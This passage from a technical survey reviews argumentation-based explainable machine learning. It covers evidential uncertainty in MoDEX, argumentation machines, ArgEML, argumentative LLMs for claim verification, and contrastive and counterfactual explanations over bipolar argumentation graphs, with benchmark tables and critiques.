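In the first row, one advocate's opinion is Dir(9, 1), with a mean of 0.9 for its own class, and the other's is Dir(1, 9). Both opinions are fairly certain, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the disagreement between them. In this case, Yoon and Kim suggest clarifying the class definitions, collecting more labels or asking a person to decide. Uncertainty within the individual opinions, as in the second row, suggests that the input is poor or unfamiliar, and a cleaner image may help.

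That advice relies on the numbers meaning what their names suggest, which training does not ensure. The loss combines the squared error of the final class probabilities, the squared error of the plausibility weights, and a penalty on the advocacy after softmax. Softmax turns both (8, 8) and (0.2, 0.2) into (0.5, 0.5). All three rows therefore have the same loss whatever the true label is, so training on the image's label does not favor one row over another. This is a new form of the earlier objection to evidential deep learning. Yoon and Kim accept it, and describe their epistemic uncertainty as a signal produced by the model's structure, not as a recovered true distribution.

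The measure they call aleatoric is the entropy of the final class probabilities, which is the total uncertainty in the standard decomposition. It equals 1 bit in every row of the table, including the one with hardly any evidence.

### How well MoDEX ranks difficult inputs

The benchmarks test whether uncertainty is higher where it should be. Yoon and Kim trained on CIFAR-10 and then mixed in images from two unfamiliar sources, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (images from 100 classes). The score for each source is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 if every unfamiliar image has a higher epistemic uncertainty than every familiar one. Given the number of images in each source, a random order would score about 28 for SVHN and 50 for CIFAR-100.

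| Method | Accuracy (%) | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Time per batch (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidential network | 88.5 | 82.3 | 87.1 | 12.5 |
| Flexible evidential network | 91.2 | 91.2 | 88.4 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 92.6 | 84.8 | 89.2 | 34.9 |
| MoDEX | 92.5 | 91.6 | 89.3 | 13.9 |

MoDEX matches the ensemble in accuracy, is clearly better at detecting house numbers and takes less than half the time. Its lead over the flexible network, an earlier method by the same researchers, is small here but grows when some classes are rare. When the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest, accuracy was 71.5% for MoDEX, 63.7% for the flexible network and 42.6% for the original one. The scores for detecting house numbers were 72.1, 62.6 and 52.0, in the same order.

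MoDEX also scores 99.2 for telling its correct labels from its errors, slightly below the ensemble's 99.3. A random ranking would score about 92, because the correct labels count as the class to find. Like the other benchmark scores, these depend only on how the uncertainty scores rank the examples, so they would not change if every uncertainty score were ten times too large.

One test image, a ship that people sometimes mistake for an aeroplane, shows how the parts work together. The training data contained many aeroplanes but few ships, and the original evidential network classified the image as an aeroplane with high confidence. In MoDEX, the shared evidence favoured "ship", the advocate for "aeroplane" added more extra evidence, and both classes had substantial plausibility. The result favoured "ship" and was close to the distribution of human annotators' answers. The researchers chose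 such images because people disagreed about them, so a few successes do not show how often this works. The numbers also don't identify which parts of the image count as evidence. Yoon and Kim mention sea texture and a ship-like outline, but that is their own reading of the image.

### A probability for every labelling

Riveret and colleagues' neural-symbolic argumentation machines combine an argumentation framework with a learned probability distribution. The researchers supply the argument graph as prior knowledge, and the network learns only how probable each labelling of that graph is. A labelling marks each argument as accepted, rejected, undecided or absent.

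The network is a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has a group of four visible units for each argument, one per label, and a layer of hidden units. The machine assigns an energy to every combination of labels, and combinations with lower energy are more probable. Extra hidden units encode three rules:

- If an attacker is accepted, the argument is rejected or absent.
- If an attacker is undecided and none is accepted, the argument is undecided or absent.
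- If a part that the argument depends on is absent, the argument is absent.

A labelling that obeys a rule gets a lower energy, and a number called the confidence value sets how much lower. The rules are therefore strong tendencies that data can outweigh. To classify a case, the program fixes the labels of the known arguments and computes the probability of each possible labelling of the rest. The network learns how the arguments' labels vary together, so the program does not need to assume that the arguments are independent.

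The test data were 2,400 fictional applications for a benefit that helps pensioners visit a spouse in hospital. An applicant must be of pensionable age, have paid enough contributions, have no more than 3,000 in capital and meet several other conditions. The researchers added 52 irrelevant facts and changed each granted benefit to a refusal with probability 0.6. The correct probability of a grant is therefore known to be 0.4 for an eligible applicant and 0 for anyone else. That uncertainty is purely aleatoric, since no amount of data would make it possible to predict which eligible applicants the random changes affect.

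The log loss in the table measures how well the probabilities fit the outcomes, and lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 77.0 | 58.3 | 0.477 |
| Neural network with two hidden layers | 80.2 | 57.3 | 0.360 |
| Argumentation machine without rules | 80.5 | 59.5 | 0.354 |
| Rules only | 80.8 | 65.7 | 0.339 |
| Rules and learning | 81.2 | 65.9 | 0.331 |

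Accuracy hardly separates the best models. If half the applicants are eligible, a program that refuses everyone is right 80% of the time. Log loss is more informative. Under the same assumption, a model built with the exact conditions and error rate would have an expected log loss of about 0.34, so the complete machine is about as good as possible. However, the rules-only version, which used the data only to set its confidence values, is nearly as good. Most of the advantage over the random forest and the neural network comes from a graph that contains the conditions behind the data, which those two models did not have.

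The graph also protects the machine from bad data. When Riveret and colleagues reversed all the labels in the training cases, the machine's accuracy stayed above 80%, while every other model fell below 70%. The rules constrained its predictions, and training stopped early because learning from such data did not help. The same mechanism would also preserve any errors in the supplied graph.

For an applicant with too much capital, the explanation is complete. The argument for granting the benefit is absent because it depends on the argument about capital, which is also absent. For an eligible applicant, the machine should give a probability of about 0.4. But if that applicant is refused, the argument for granting the benefit is absent even though all its parts are accepted, and Riveret and colleagues acknowledge that the system has no logical explanation for this. The system therefore explains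 the certain refusals, but only measures the uncertainty of the others without giving a reason for them.

### Definite and plausible answers

In *Argumentation-based Explainable Machine Learning (ArgEML)* (2022), Prentzas, Gavrielidou and colleagues include uncertainty in the prediction. A label is plausible if an acceptable set of arguments supports it, and definite if no acceptable set supports the other label. If both labels are plausible, the system reports a dilemma with the arguments for each.

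They applied the method to 445 image regions from examinations of the womb, 209 benign and 236 malignant, each described by nine texture measurements. The first step is to train a random forest on 400 regions and select a few of its rules. Two rules for "benign" and two for "malignant" covered nearly all the training data, and each was right for 72% to 79% of the regions it covered. A typical region satisfied two rules, usually with the same conclusion. Rules for opposite labels conflicted on at most 20 of the 400 regions.

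The second step looks for exceptions. For example, one rule predicts "malignant" if contrast is at most 5.03 and entropy is above 1.30. A new rule, which takes priority over the first, predicts "benign" if homogeneity is above 0.50 and energy is at most 0.05. Adding this exception raised the first rule's accuracy from 72% to 82%. The third step adds priorities between rules that still conflict.

On the 45 test regions, the finished system gave 32 definite correct answers (71%), 8 definite wrong answers (18%) and 5 dilemmas (11%). Its definite answers were therefore right 80% of the time. Tossing a coin for the dilemmas would have given an overall accuracy of about 77%, so abstaining gained roughly three percentage points. With so few regions, this is weak evidence that the dilemmas are the harder cases.

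The number of dilemmas also depends on how hard the developers try to remove them. They had set limits of 20% for errors and 30% for dilemmas in advance. A "benign" rule and a "malignant" rule conflicted on eight training regions. Most were benign, so the "benign" rule got priority, except where a measure of homogeneity is between 0.454 and 0.46. A future region in that range can get a definite answer because of a handful of examples. Leaving the conflict unresolved would have preserved the epistemic uncertainty.

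Prentzas and colleagues then group the training regions by the arguments that decided them. The largest group, with 170 regions, had an accuracy of 83%, and the next, with 142, had 78%. Two small groups of 14 and 16 regions had about 70%. Another 42 regions fell into two kinds of dilemma. A doctor could use these figures as a rough confidence for each type of explanation, and so get a number along with the reasons. But the figures are probably too high, because they come from the data that shaped the rules.

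### Reasons, measured uncertainty or both

| System | Reasons a user can trace | Measure of uncertainty | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-based graph | Past cases and their exceptions | None | – |
| Deep Arguing | Training examples and weighted edges, but not why the network set them | Final strengths of all the classes | Accuracy of the label only |
| MoDEX | None, only amounts of evidence per class | Second-order distribution | Ranking of errors and unfamiliar images |
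| Argumentation machine | Supplied rules, with gaps in uncertain cases | Probability of each labelling | Log loss on fictional cases |
| ArgEML | Learned rules and priorities | Dilemmas, and accuracy by type of explanation | 45 test regions for the dilemmas, training data for the groups |

The argumentation machine and ArgEML come closest to offering both. The machine's probabilities can express aleatoric uncertainty well, but they come from one set of trained weights and do not reflect how different training data would have changed them. ArgEML's dilemmas could come from either kind of uncertainty. Its rules also apply to values far outside the training data. For example, if a "benign" rule only requires a region's mean and entropy to be above a threshold, a region where both are many times higher than any in the training set still satisfies the rule and can get a definite answer. Of the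 five systems, only MoDEX was tested on inputs of an unfamiliar kind.

ArgEML's grouping could be applied to Deep Arguing without retraining. A developer could take images not used in training, sort them by the gap between the two strongest classes, and count how often the label is right at each size of gap. Separate counts for images that attack nearly every example and images that attack almost none would show whether the edges add information about errors beyond what the gap provides.

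## Language models that argue for and against a claim

Case-based classifiers and Deep Arguing take their arguments from labelled training examples. A large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text, can write its own. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses this ability to build a classifier that labels a claim true or false. The classifier, which the paper calls an argumentative LLM or ArgLLM, also outputs the arguments and numbers that produced the label.

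### From a claim to a verdict

In the simplest version, which has a depth of one, the program works as follows:

1. It asks the model for one short argument that supports the claim and one that attacks it.
2. It asks the model how confident it is, from 0% to 100%, that each argument makes a compelling case. The answer becomes the argument's base score.
3. It gives the claim a base score, which is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's stated confidence that the claim is true.
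4. DF-QuAD combines the scores, and the label is "true" if the claim's final strength is above 0.5.

At a depth of two, each argument also gets one supporting and one attacking argument of its own. *ArgLLM-App* (2026), an interactive version of the system, still obtains its base scores from verbalised confidence, the confidence that the model states in its answer.

One of the test claims is "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain". The language model Mixtral generated a supporting argument that Kepler's works were once controversial, and an attacking argument about the lack of precise historical records. It gave the first a score of 0.85 and the second 0.70. With a neutral base score of 0.5, the claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575, so the label is "true".

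Freedman and colleagues report a final strength of 0.75 for this claim, which DF-QuAD produces only if the claim's own base score was about 0.71. So the claim was already on the "true" side before the arguments were applied, and the two arguments together added only 0.04. Yet Mixtral answered "false" when asked for a plain true or false, so its answer apparently disagreed with its stated confidence.

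With a neutral base score, the label depends only on which of the two arguments scores higher. If the base score is estimated instead, the arguments often can't change the label. Here the arguments' scores differ by 0.15, so they can change the label only if the claim's estimated base score is between about 0.41 and 0.59.

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim contains common misconceptions, StrategyClaim needs several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical exam questions. They describe the method's accuracy as comparable to asking the model directly or letting it reason step by step first. They also measured the accuracy of the model's stated confidence in the claim without any arguments, to see what the arguments added. Across 22 combinations of model and dataset, adding one argument on each side raised accuracy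 in 10, lowered it in 6 and made no difference in 6. The average gain was about 0.3 percentage points. With a neutral base score, the system was less accurate than the stated confidence alone in 20 of the 22 combinations.

### Four ways to score an argument

Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, looked for a better source of argument scores than asking the model. They tried three alternatives, all of which have the model generate ten samples and measure how much these differ:

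- Semantic entropy groups samples with the same meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups, so it is 0 if all ten make the same point.
- Eccentricity uses a second model to estimate how far each sample implies the others. It arranges the samples in a space according to these estimates and measures their average distance from the centre.
- LUQ (long-text uncertainty quantification) estimates whether each pair of samples agrees or conflicts, and averages the results.

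These methods measure whether a model keeps making the same argument, not whether the argument is good. If a model always defends a false claim with the same popular myth, the myth gets a high score. All the samples also come from one set of trained weights, so their spread misses part of the epistemic uncertainty.

The comparison used the same three sets of claims and three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini. With two depths and two ways of setting the claim's base score, there were 36 configurations. Semantic entropy needs word probabilities that the software could not get from GPT-4o mini, so the comparison included it in only 24. Zhou and colleagues also fixed an error in the original instructions, which told the model to write an attack only if the claim might be true.

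On TruthfulClaim at a depth of one, asking directly had the highest accuracy in 25 of the 36 configurations, including one tie, and was not significantly worse than the best method in the other 11. LUQ had the highest accuracy in 10 configurations, and semantic entropy and eccentricity in one each.

| Model | Claim's base score | Asking directly | Semantic entropy | Eccentricity | LUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
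| Llama 3.1 8B | Neutral | 0.626 | 0.604 | 0.514 | 0.556 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Estimated | 0.664 | 0.650 | 0.606 | 0.668 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Neutral | 0.682 | 0.516 | 0.504 | 0.560 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Estimated | 0.732 | 0.746 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| GPT-4o mini | Neutral | 0.748 | – | 0.512 | 0.610 |
| GPT-4o mini | Estimated | 0.816 | – | 0.722 | 0.780 |

Gemma's results depend heavily on the claim's own base score. Semantic entropy did little better than chance when that score was neutral, but was the best of the four methods when it was estimated. The sampling methods can't score the claim, because the model did not write it, so the estimated base score always comes from asking the model for its confidence directly. Most of the accuracy with an estimated base score therefore comes from this verbalised confidence, whichever method scored the arguments. Asking directly did best in 16 of the 18 configurations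 with a neutral base score, but in only 9 of the 18 with an estimated one.

Zhou and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and much stronger models than the three they used are now available. With 500 claims and a neutral base score, two methods had to differ by five or six percentage points for the difference to count as significant, so a method described as "not significantly worse" may still be worse.

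The comparison also put the sampling methods at a disadvantage. Their raw results don't always lie between 0 and 1, so Zhou and colleagues sorted them into 20 groups of equal size and spread the groups evenly over that range. An argument's score then depends only on its rank among the other arguments, so half of the arguments score below 0.5 even if all of them are excellent. The researchers acknowledge that this probably hurt the three methods.

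However, the rescaling explains little of the difference between 0.748 and 0.610 for GPT-4o mini if supporters and attackers shared one ranking. At a depth of one with a neutral base score, only the order of the supporter's and attacker's scores matters, and ranking preserves that order except for ties.

### More accurate but worse as probabilities

Zhou and colleagues also calculated Brier scores, treating the claim's final strength as the probability that it is true. Asking directly had the best score in 18 configurations, LUQ in 9, semantic entropy in 7 and eccentricity in 2. For comparison, answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25. The table gives results for asking directly at a depth of one.

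| Model and claims | Accuracy, neutral | Accuracy, estimated | Brier, neutral | Brier, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulClaim | 0.626 | 0.664 | 0.217 | 0.253 |
| Llama, StrategyClaim | 0.594 | 0.600 | 0.239 | 0.324 |
| Gemma, TruthfulClaim | 0.682 | 0.732 | 0.234 | 0.209 |
| Gemma, MedClaim | 0.596 | 0.578 | 0.297 | 0.328 |
| GPT-4o mini, TruthfulClaim | 0.748 | 0.816 | 0.170 | 0.135 |
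| GPT-4o mini, MedClaim | 0.638 | 0.718 | 0.220 | 0.187 |

Using Llama's own estimate for the claim made the labels slightly more accurate but the final strengths much worse as probabilities. In 11 of the 36 configurations, the strengths from asking directly scored worse than 0.25, which is the score for assigning every claim a probability of 50%.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that their results support earlier findings that verbalised confidence can be well calibrated. The strongest evidence comes from GPT-4o mini, whose Brier scores stayed below 0.25 in all 12 of its configurations. But a good Brier score can also come from separating true claims from false ones, and the study doesn't report calibration separately.

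### Comparing arguments in pairs

A model that scores arguments one at a time may use the scale inconsistently. Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, expect it to be easier for a model to say which of two arguments is stronger. Their system, whose name stands for adaptive reasoning trees, changes how the arguments get their base scores:

1. A judge, which can be a larger model than the one that wrote the arguments, scores each argument from 0 to 1.
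2. The judge compares every supporter with every attacker and picks the stronger one or declares a tie.
3. A Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from wins and losses, gives each argument a strength θ. The probability that argument a beats argument b is θₐ / (θₐ + θ_b), and all the strengths add up to 1.
4. The new base score is the average of the judge's score and θ.

DF-QuAD then combines the new scores as before. With one argument on each side there is only one comparison, so the winner gets a θ of 1 and the loser gets 0. If the supporter wins in the Kepler example, its score rises from 0.85 to 0.925, the attacker's falls from 0.70 to 0.35, and a neutral claim ends at 0.79. If the attacker wins, the claim ends at 0.29. The judge's single either-or choice decides the label and moves the final strength far from the original 0.575.

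Wadhwa and colleagues observe that ART's final strengths are further from 0.5 than ArgLLM's, and describe them as "more decisive" and calibrated. But a strength far from 0.5 can still be wrong, and they report no Brier score or other test of calibration. The θ values are also shares, so they shrink as arguments are added. Four equally strong arguments get 0.25 each, while ten get 0.1 each.

The researchers had five models write arguments about the same three sets of claims. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, ART was more accurate than ArgLLM in 14 of 15 cases at a depth of one. At a depth of two, with one argument on each side, ART was less accurate in all 15, although the paper also describes ART as ahead when it compares tree sizes. These are the percentages when Llama 3.3 70B both wrote and judged the arguments.

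| Claims | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | ArgLLM, depth 1 | ART, depth 1 | ArgLLM, depth 2 | ART, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedClaim | 76.0 | 74.3 | 67.7 | 69.0 | 67.1 | 56.0 |
| StrategyClaim | 81.0 | 82.4 | 68.4 | 75.8 | 68.2 | 58.2 |
| TruthfulClaim | 81.6 | 83.6 | 68.4 | 79.4 | 74.8 | 63.0 |

For the strongest model, a direct answer was better than either kind of argument graph. ART looks better when smaller models write the arguments, but much of the improvement comes from the large model that judges them. On TruthfulClaim, Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 63.0% when asked directly and 75.6% with ART and the 70B judge. The judge reached 81.6% without any arguments.

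### Newer models and trained scores

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* tests a much newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about debates, such as which side won. The model answered 74.4% correctly when asked directly. ArgLLM with a neutral base score answered 65.7% correctly at a depth of one and 64.6% at a depth of two, so it was still less accurate than direct questioning even with a better model.

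The researchers then designed their own version for debates. The model writes arguments from each real speaker's point of view, and it scores an argument's validity separately from how well the argument supports or attacks its target. The claim's base score comes from a second model that specialises in choosing between given answers. This version reached 78.4% accuracy, compared with 77.0% for the second model alone. Replacing the claim's base score with 0.5 reduced accuracy to 74.8%.

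The arguments helped most when the second model was unsure. On the roughly 1,270 questions where its confidence was at least 0.8, they corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. On the rest, they produced a net gain of about 39 correct answers. This is expected under DF-QuAD, since a claim that starts near 0.5 needs only a small change in score to switch its label. The result also suggests generating arguments only for doubtful cases.

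*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl et al., 2026) trains a scorer for the arguments instead of relying on the model's stated confidence. Qwen3-8B writes as many arguments on each side as it judges valid. The claim starts with a strength of 0.5, and the system has a third label, "uncertain", for final strengths between one third and two thirds. The scorer first learns to reproduce the scores that Qwen3-8B gives individual arguments when asked. It then trains on the claims' correct labels, converted to target strengths of 1 for true, 0.5 for uncertain and 0 for false. When the final strength misses the target, training works back through DF-QuAD to adjust the arguments' scores.

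The tests used a balanced set of 750 claims and AVeriTeC, a collection of 1,746 real-world claims. Accuracy on AVeriTeC is averaged over the three labels, so guessing would give 0.33. The last column measures how well the scores match an expected ranking of arguments from strong to weak, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Source of the argument scores | Balanced set | AVeriTeC | Match with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
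| 0.5 for every argument | 0.555 | 0.405 | – |
| Asking Qwen3-8B | 0.585 | 0.406 | 0.878 |
| Training on claim labels | 0.677 | 0.460 | 0.709 |
| Training on claim labels, rankings and paraphrases | 0.584 | 0.466 | 0.921 |
| No arguments, direct answer | 0.635 | 0.454 | – |

If every argument scores 0.5, the only information left is how many arguments the model wrote on each side. Asking for scores barely improved on using these counts alone. Training improved both results, but some of the gain on the balanced set may come from the scorer learning to recognise the type of claim, because the uncertain claims there come from a different collection than the true and false ones. The AVeriTeC test leaves out claims with too little evidence, so it covers uncertainty from conflicting evidence but not from thin evidence.

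### Does a better label mean better scores?

Nobody has correct scores for the individual arguments, so Zhou and colleagues judge the scores by the accuracy of the claim's label. They reason that arguments for a wrong label should generally be less convincing, and that a good method should give them less confidence. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable test of whether the scores are useful, but not of whether they are calibrated.

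At a depth of one, DF-QuAD uses only the difference between the two scores, so a neutral claim ends at 0.575 whether the scores are 0.25 and 0.10 or 0.85 and 0.70. Subtracting 0.6 from both scores therefore changes neither the accuracy nor the Brier score, although at most one of the two pairs can be calibrated.

Training on claim labels made the scorer more accurate but worse at ranking arguments. Its accuracy on the balanced set rose from 0.585 to 0.677, while its match with the expected ranking fell from 0.878 to 0.709. Adding rankings and paraphrases to the training raised the match to 0.921, but accuracy dropped back to 0.584. The expected rankings came from GPT-5 and were checked by another language model, so they are not a human standard.

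It is also unclear what a calibrated argument score would be. The instructions call for one number to cover both whether an argument is true and how well it supports the claim. It may be certain that Kepler's works were controversial, but that can still be weak evidence that Spain banned them. A probability needs an event that either happens or doesn't, and "this argument is compelling" doesn't describe one until someone defines "compelling". *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which uses a QBAF to review AI-written descriptions of data, more cautiously calls its strengths "comparison scores, not calibrated probabilities".

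### What "faithful by construction" covers

Another objection is that the written arguments may not be the reasons behind the model's own answer. The program asks for an argument on each side, and the model can usually write both, whatever it would have answered on its own. Freedman and colleagues reply that the arguments are faithful to the system's decision because DF-QuAD calculates the label from them. In step-by-step reasoning, by contrast, a model may reach its answer in a different way from the one it writes down.

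The reply is correct for the final calculation. The graph, the scores, the formula and the threshold determine the label, so anyone can recompute it. Freedman and colleagues also prove that raising the score of an argument for the claim never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising the score of an argument against it never raises that strength. Someone who disputes a score can therefore see exactly how it affects the result.

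The guarantee applies only after the language model has produced the arguments and the scores. It doesn't cover whether the arguments are true or whether the model left out a better one, as Freedman and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper. It also doesn't explain why the model gave one argument 0.85 and another 0.70, since those scores come from the same kind of opaque calculation as a direct answer.

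The gap is largest when the model also estimates the claim's base score, and that version is usually the more accurate one. In the Kepler example, the base score was about 0.71, and the arguments raised it to 0.75. A reader can check how the arguments added 0.04, but has no explanation for the base score, which was already high enough to classify the claim as true.

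## How people question and correct the argument graph

A doctor who distrusts a classifier's label can use an argument graph to ask why the classifier assigned that class, why it did not assign another, which argument mattered most and what would have changed the result. Each question needs its own calculation. The doctor can also correct a faulty argument, but what the correction affects depends on whether the graph is the classifier or only describes it.

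### Why a zebra, and why not a horse?

*Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) uses a QBAF small enough to work through by hand. It has three class arguments ("zebra", "horse" and "tiger") and two feature arguments ("has stripes" and "is a herbivore"). Both features support "zebra". "Is a herbivore" also supports "horse" and attacks "tiger", while "has stripes" attacks "horse" and supports "tiger". Every base score is 0.5.

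Under DF-QuAD, the two supporters of "zebra" have a combined strength of 0.75 and raise the strength of "zebra" to 0.875. "Horse" and "tiger" each have a supporter and an attacker of the same strength, so both stay at 0.5.

To answer "why zebra?", a program calculates how much each argument contributes to the final strength. There are three common ways to do this:

- **Removal:** delete the argument and recompute. Without stripes, "zebra" has a strength of 0.75, so stripes contribute 0.125.
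- **Gradient:** change the argument's base score slightly and divide the effect by the change. Raising stripes by 0.01 raises "zebra" by 0.0025, which gives 0.25.
- **Shapley value:** add the arguments one at a time in every possible order and average the effect. Stripes add 0.25 if they come before "herbivore" and 0.125 if they come after it, so the average is 0.1875.

"Herbivore" gets the same three values. Only the Shapley values add up to 0.375, the full rise from 0.5 to 0.875. The removal values add up to 0.25 because when one feature is removed, the other partly makes up for it. If both features had a strength of 1, both removal values would be 0, the same problem as with the two warning signs of a disease.

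*Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) extends the three measures to sets of arguments. In one of its examples, two arguments each lower a claim's strength alone but raise it together. The question "Which argument matters most?" may therefore have no good answer if the answer must be a single argument.

To answer "why a zebra rather than a horse?", Yin and colleagues subtract an argument's contribution to "horse" from its contribution to "zebra".

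| Argument | Measure | Effect on "zebra" | Effect on "horse" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | Removal | 0.125 | −0.25 | 0.375 |
| Stripes | Gradient | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Stripes | Shapley | 0.19 | −0.25 | 0.44 |
| Herbivore | Removal | 0.125 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| Herbivore | Gradient | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Herbivore | Shapley | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

The whole lead of "zebra" over "horse" comes from stripes. "Herbivore" supports both classes equally but counts slightly in favour of "horse", because DF-QuAD gives a supporter less effect when the claim already has another, as "zebra" does.

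Contrasting two labels can reveal an influence that the contributions to a single label don't show. Yin and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, using the risk labels low, medium and high. They planted a racial bias by relabelling 70% of the low-risk African-American defendants as medium and about 70% of the medium-risk ones as high. They then trained a small neural network and translated it into a QBAF. For one defendant whom the network labelled medium, race had the smallest contribution of the eight features (−0.02), but in the contrast between medium and low it had the largest (0.28). This is probably because the bias moves some people into the medium group and others out of it, so its effects on the medium label nearly cancel out.

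The researchers chose 141 defendants for whom changing only the race turned "medium" into "low", so race certainly mattered in every case. The average rank of race rose from 5.2 to 2.6. The test shows that ordinary contributions can miss a known bias, but it does not measure how often a contrast would wrongly suggest that a fair classifier is biased.

### What would change the result

A strength change explanation is a set of new base scores that would put the arguments' final strengths in a desired order. In *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026) let the user choose which arguments may change. The best explanation has the smallest total change.

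Suppose someone wants "horse" to beat "zebra" and may change only the two features. If stripes have a score of s and "herbivore" has a score of h, the lead of "zebra" over "horse" is

s × (2 − h) / 2

This is never negative, so "horse" can at best tie, and only if s is 0, which means no strength change explanation exists. If the class arguments may change too, the smallest change that works is to raise the base score of "horse" from 0.5 to just above 0.875. That has a very different meaning, because the evidence stays the same and a horse is treated as highly plausible from the start.

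Kampik and colleagues prove that no explanation exists when none of the changeable arguments has a path to the classes whose order is wrong, or when two classes have the same attackers and supporters and their own base scores are fixed. In other cases, a program has to search for an explanation. Theirs repeatedly adjusts the base scores in whatever direction reduces the violations of the desired order. They tested it on 100 random graphs of each shape, with layers like those of a neural network.

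| Arguments per layer | Only the first layer may change | Only the middle layers may change | All may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 32, 16, 3 | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| 8, 32, 16, 8 | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| 8, 64, 16, 8, 3 | 3% | 87% | 100% |
| 8, 64, 16, 8, 8 | 0% | 24% | 99% |

In a graph of a classifier, the first layer usually represents the input, so a rejected loan applicant who asks what to change is asking about that layer. The search almost always failed there. But the test required a complete order of all three or eight final arguments, whereas changing a label only requires a different argument to rank first. A failed search also doesn't prove that no solution exists.

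These calculations show how strongly a label depends on an argument, but not how likely the argument is to be wrong. "Zebra" leads "horse" only because of the stripes, and a user cannot tell from the graph whether the stripes could be shadows.

### Explanations as dialogues

Another way to explain a label is to have two sides take turns arguing about it. Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A Top-Level Model of Case-Based Argumentation for Explanation*, base such a dialogue on how lawyers argue from precedents, using the training examples as the precedents. The method needs two possible outcomes and features that are known to tend to favour one or the other, for instance that a higher income favours a loan.

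The proponent defends the classifier's label by citing a similar past case with the same outcome. The opponent can point out a relevant difference or cite a past case with the other outcome. The proponent then argues that the difference matters less. Suppose a classifier grants a loan, and the proponent cites an earlier borrower with the same income. The opponent objects that the earlier borrower, unlike the applicant, had no debts. The proponent replies that the applicant's longer employment makes up for the debts.

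The method needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. The dialogue shows how past cases can justify a label, but the classifier may have reached it in a completely different way. Prakken and Ratsma tested the model on three datasets and concluded that it may be feasible in practice. They also found many possible explanations to choose from, and found that the explanations contained too many features.

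Kori, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, train the debaters. An exchange works as follows:

1. Training gives each class an agent and a set of typical image features, which serve as that agent's arguments.
2. For a new image, the agent of the predicted class is the proponent and the agent of the second-best class is the opponent.
3. The agents take turns to put forward one feature each.
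4. Each agent recalculates its own confidence in the predicted class after the other's turn. If the confidence falls, it records the new feature as an attack, and otherwise as a support.
5. The exchange ends when the agents agree or when the new features are too similar to earlier ones.

The exchange is "free" because the agents can interpret the same argument differently. In one of the paper's examples, two people discuss a pizzeria, and one cites the pineapple on the pizza as a reason not to go. The other likes pineapple and takes it as a reason to go.

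The researchers tested the method on photographs of animal and human faces with two types of network. For the trained networks, the exchanged features were enough to recover the classifier's label for at least 96% of the images. The researchers also measured how often the agents ended up agreeing and how often the opponent adopted the proponent's original position. For comparison, they ran the same tests on untrained networks with random weights.

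| Network and images | Agreement, trained | Agreement, untrained | Opponent persuaded, trained | Opponent persuaded, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, animals | 24% | 26% | 27% | 77% |
| DenseNet, people | 42% | 9% | 33% | 38% |
| ResNet, animals | 57% | 13% | 48% | 16% |
| ResNet, people | 31% | 45% | 24% | 71% |

The table does not support Kori and colleagues' conclusion that agents agree less and persuade each other less often when the model is uncertain. The opponent gave in more often with the untrained network in three of the four comparisons, and the agents agreed more often in two. Networks trained on partly wrong labels produced more agreement than properly trained ones in all four comparisons. The rates of agreement and persuasion are therefore poor measures of a model's uncertainty. They might still be useful for single images if labels turned out to be wrong more often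 when a debate ends without agreement.

### Evidence before a recommendation

All the methods so far start from a label and explain it. People who see a recommendation first may accept or dismiss it without thinking much about the alternatives. Tim Miller's evaluative AI approach instead presents several options with the evidence for and against each. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) suggests using QBAFs with weighted edges to do this. The final strengths rank the options, and the person decides.

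Their example has one layer each for symptoms, diagnoses and treatments. With neutral starting numbers, a drug that opens the airways scores 0.31, and antivirals and antibiotics tie at 0.40, a tie that a system would hide if it had to name one treatment.

However, the tie may depend on the formula. The work on contrastive explanations has a very similar treatment graph, also with neutral starting numbers, but uses quadratic energy, which gives antivirals a strength of 0.36 and antibiotics 0.24. In that graph, a high white blood cell count is the strongest symptom in favour of antibiotics over antivirals, but it hardly affects the strength of antivirals, so a doctor who asked only "why antivirals?" would probably overlook it.

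Yin and colleagues list principles that a ranking should satisfy. For example, more evidence for an option should never lower its rank, and options with the same evidence should rank equally. Several existing semantics meet both requirements. Another principle is robustness: small changes to the evidence should not greatly reorder the options. It is unclear whether any current semantics ensures this. Without robustness, a ranking can look definite when the options are practically tied. Their position paper includes no experiments, so it does not show whether people decide better with such a ranking.

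### Removing, adding and doubting arguments

Someone who disagrees with the label "zebra" can change the graph in several ways. The table shows the effects under DF-QuAD.

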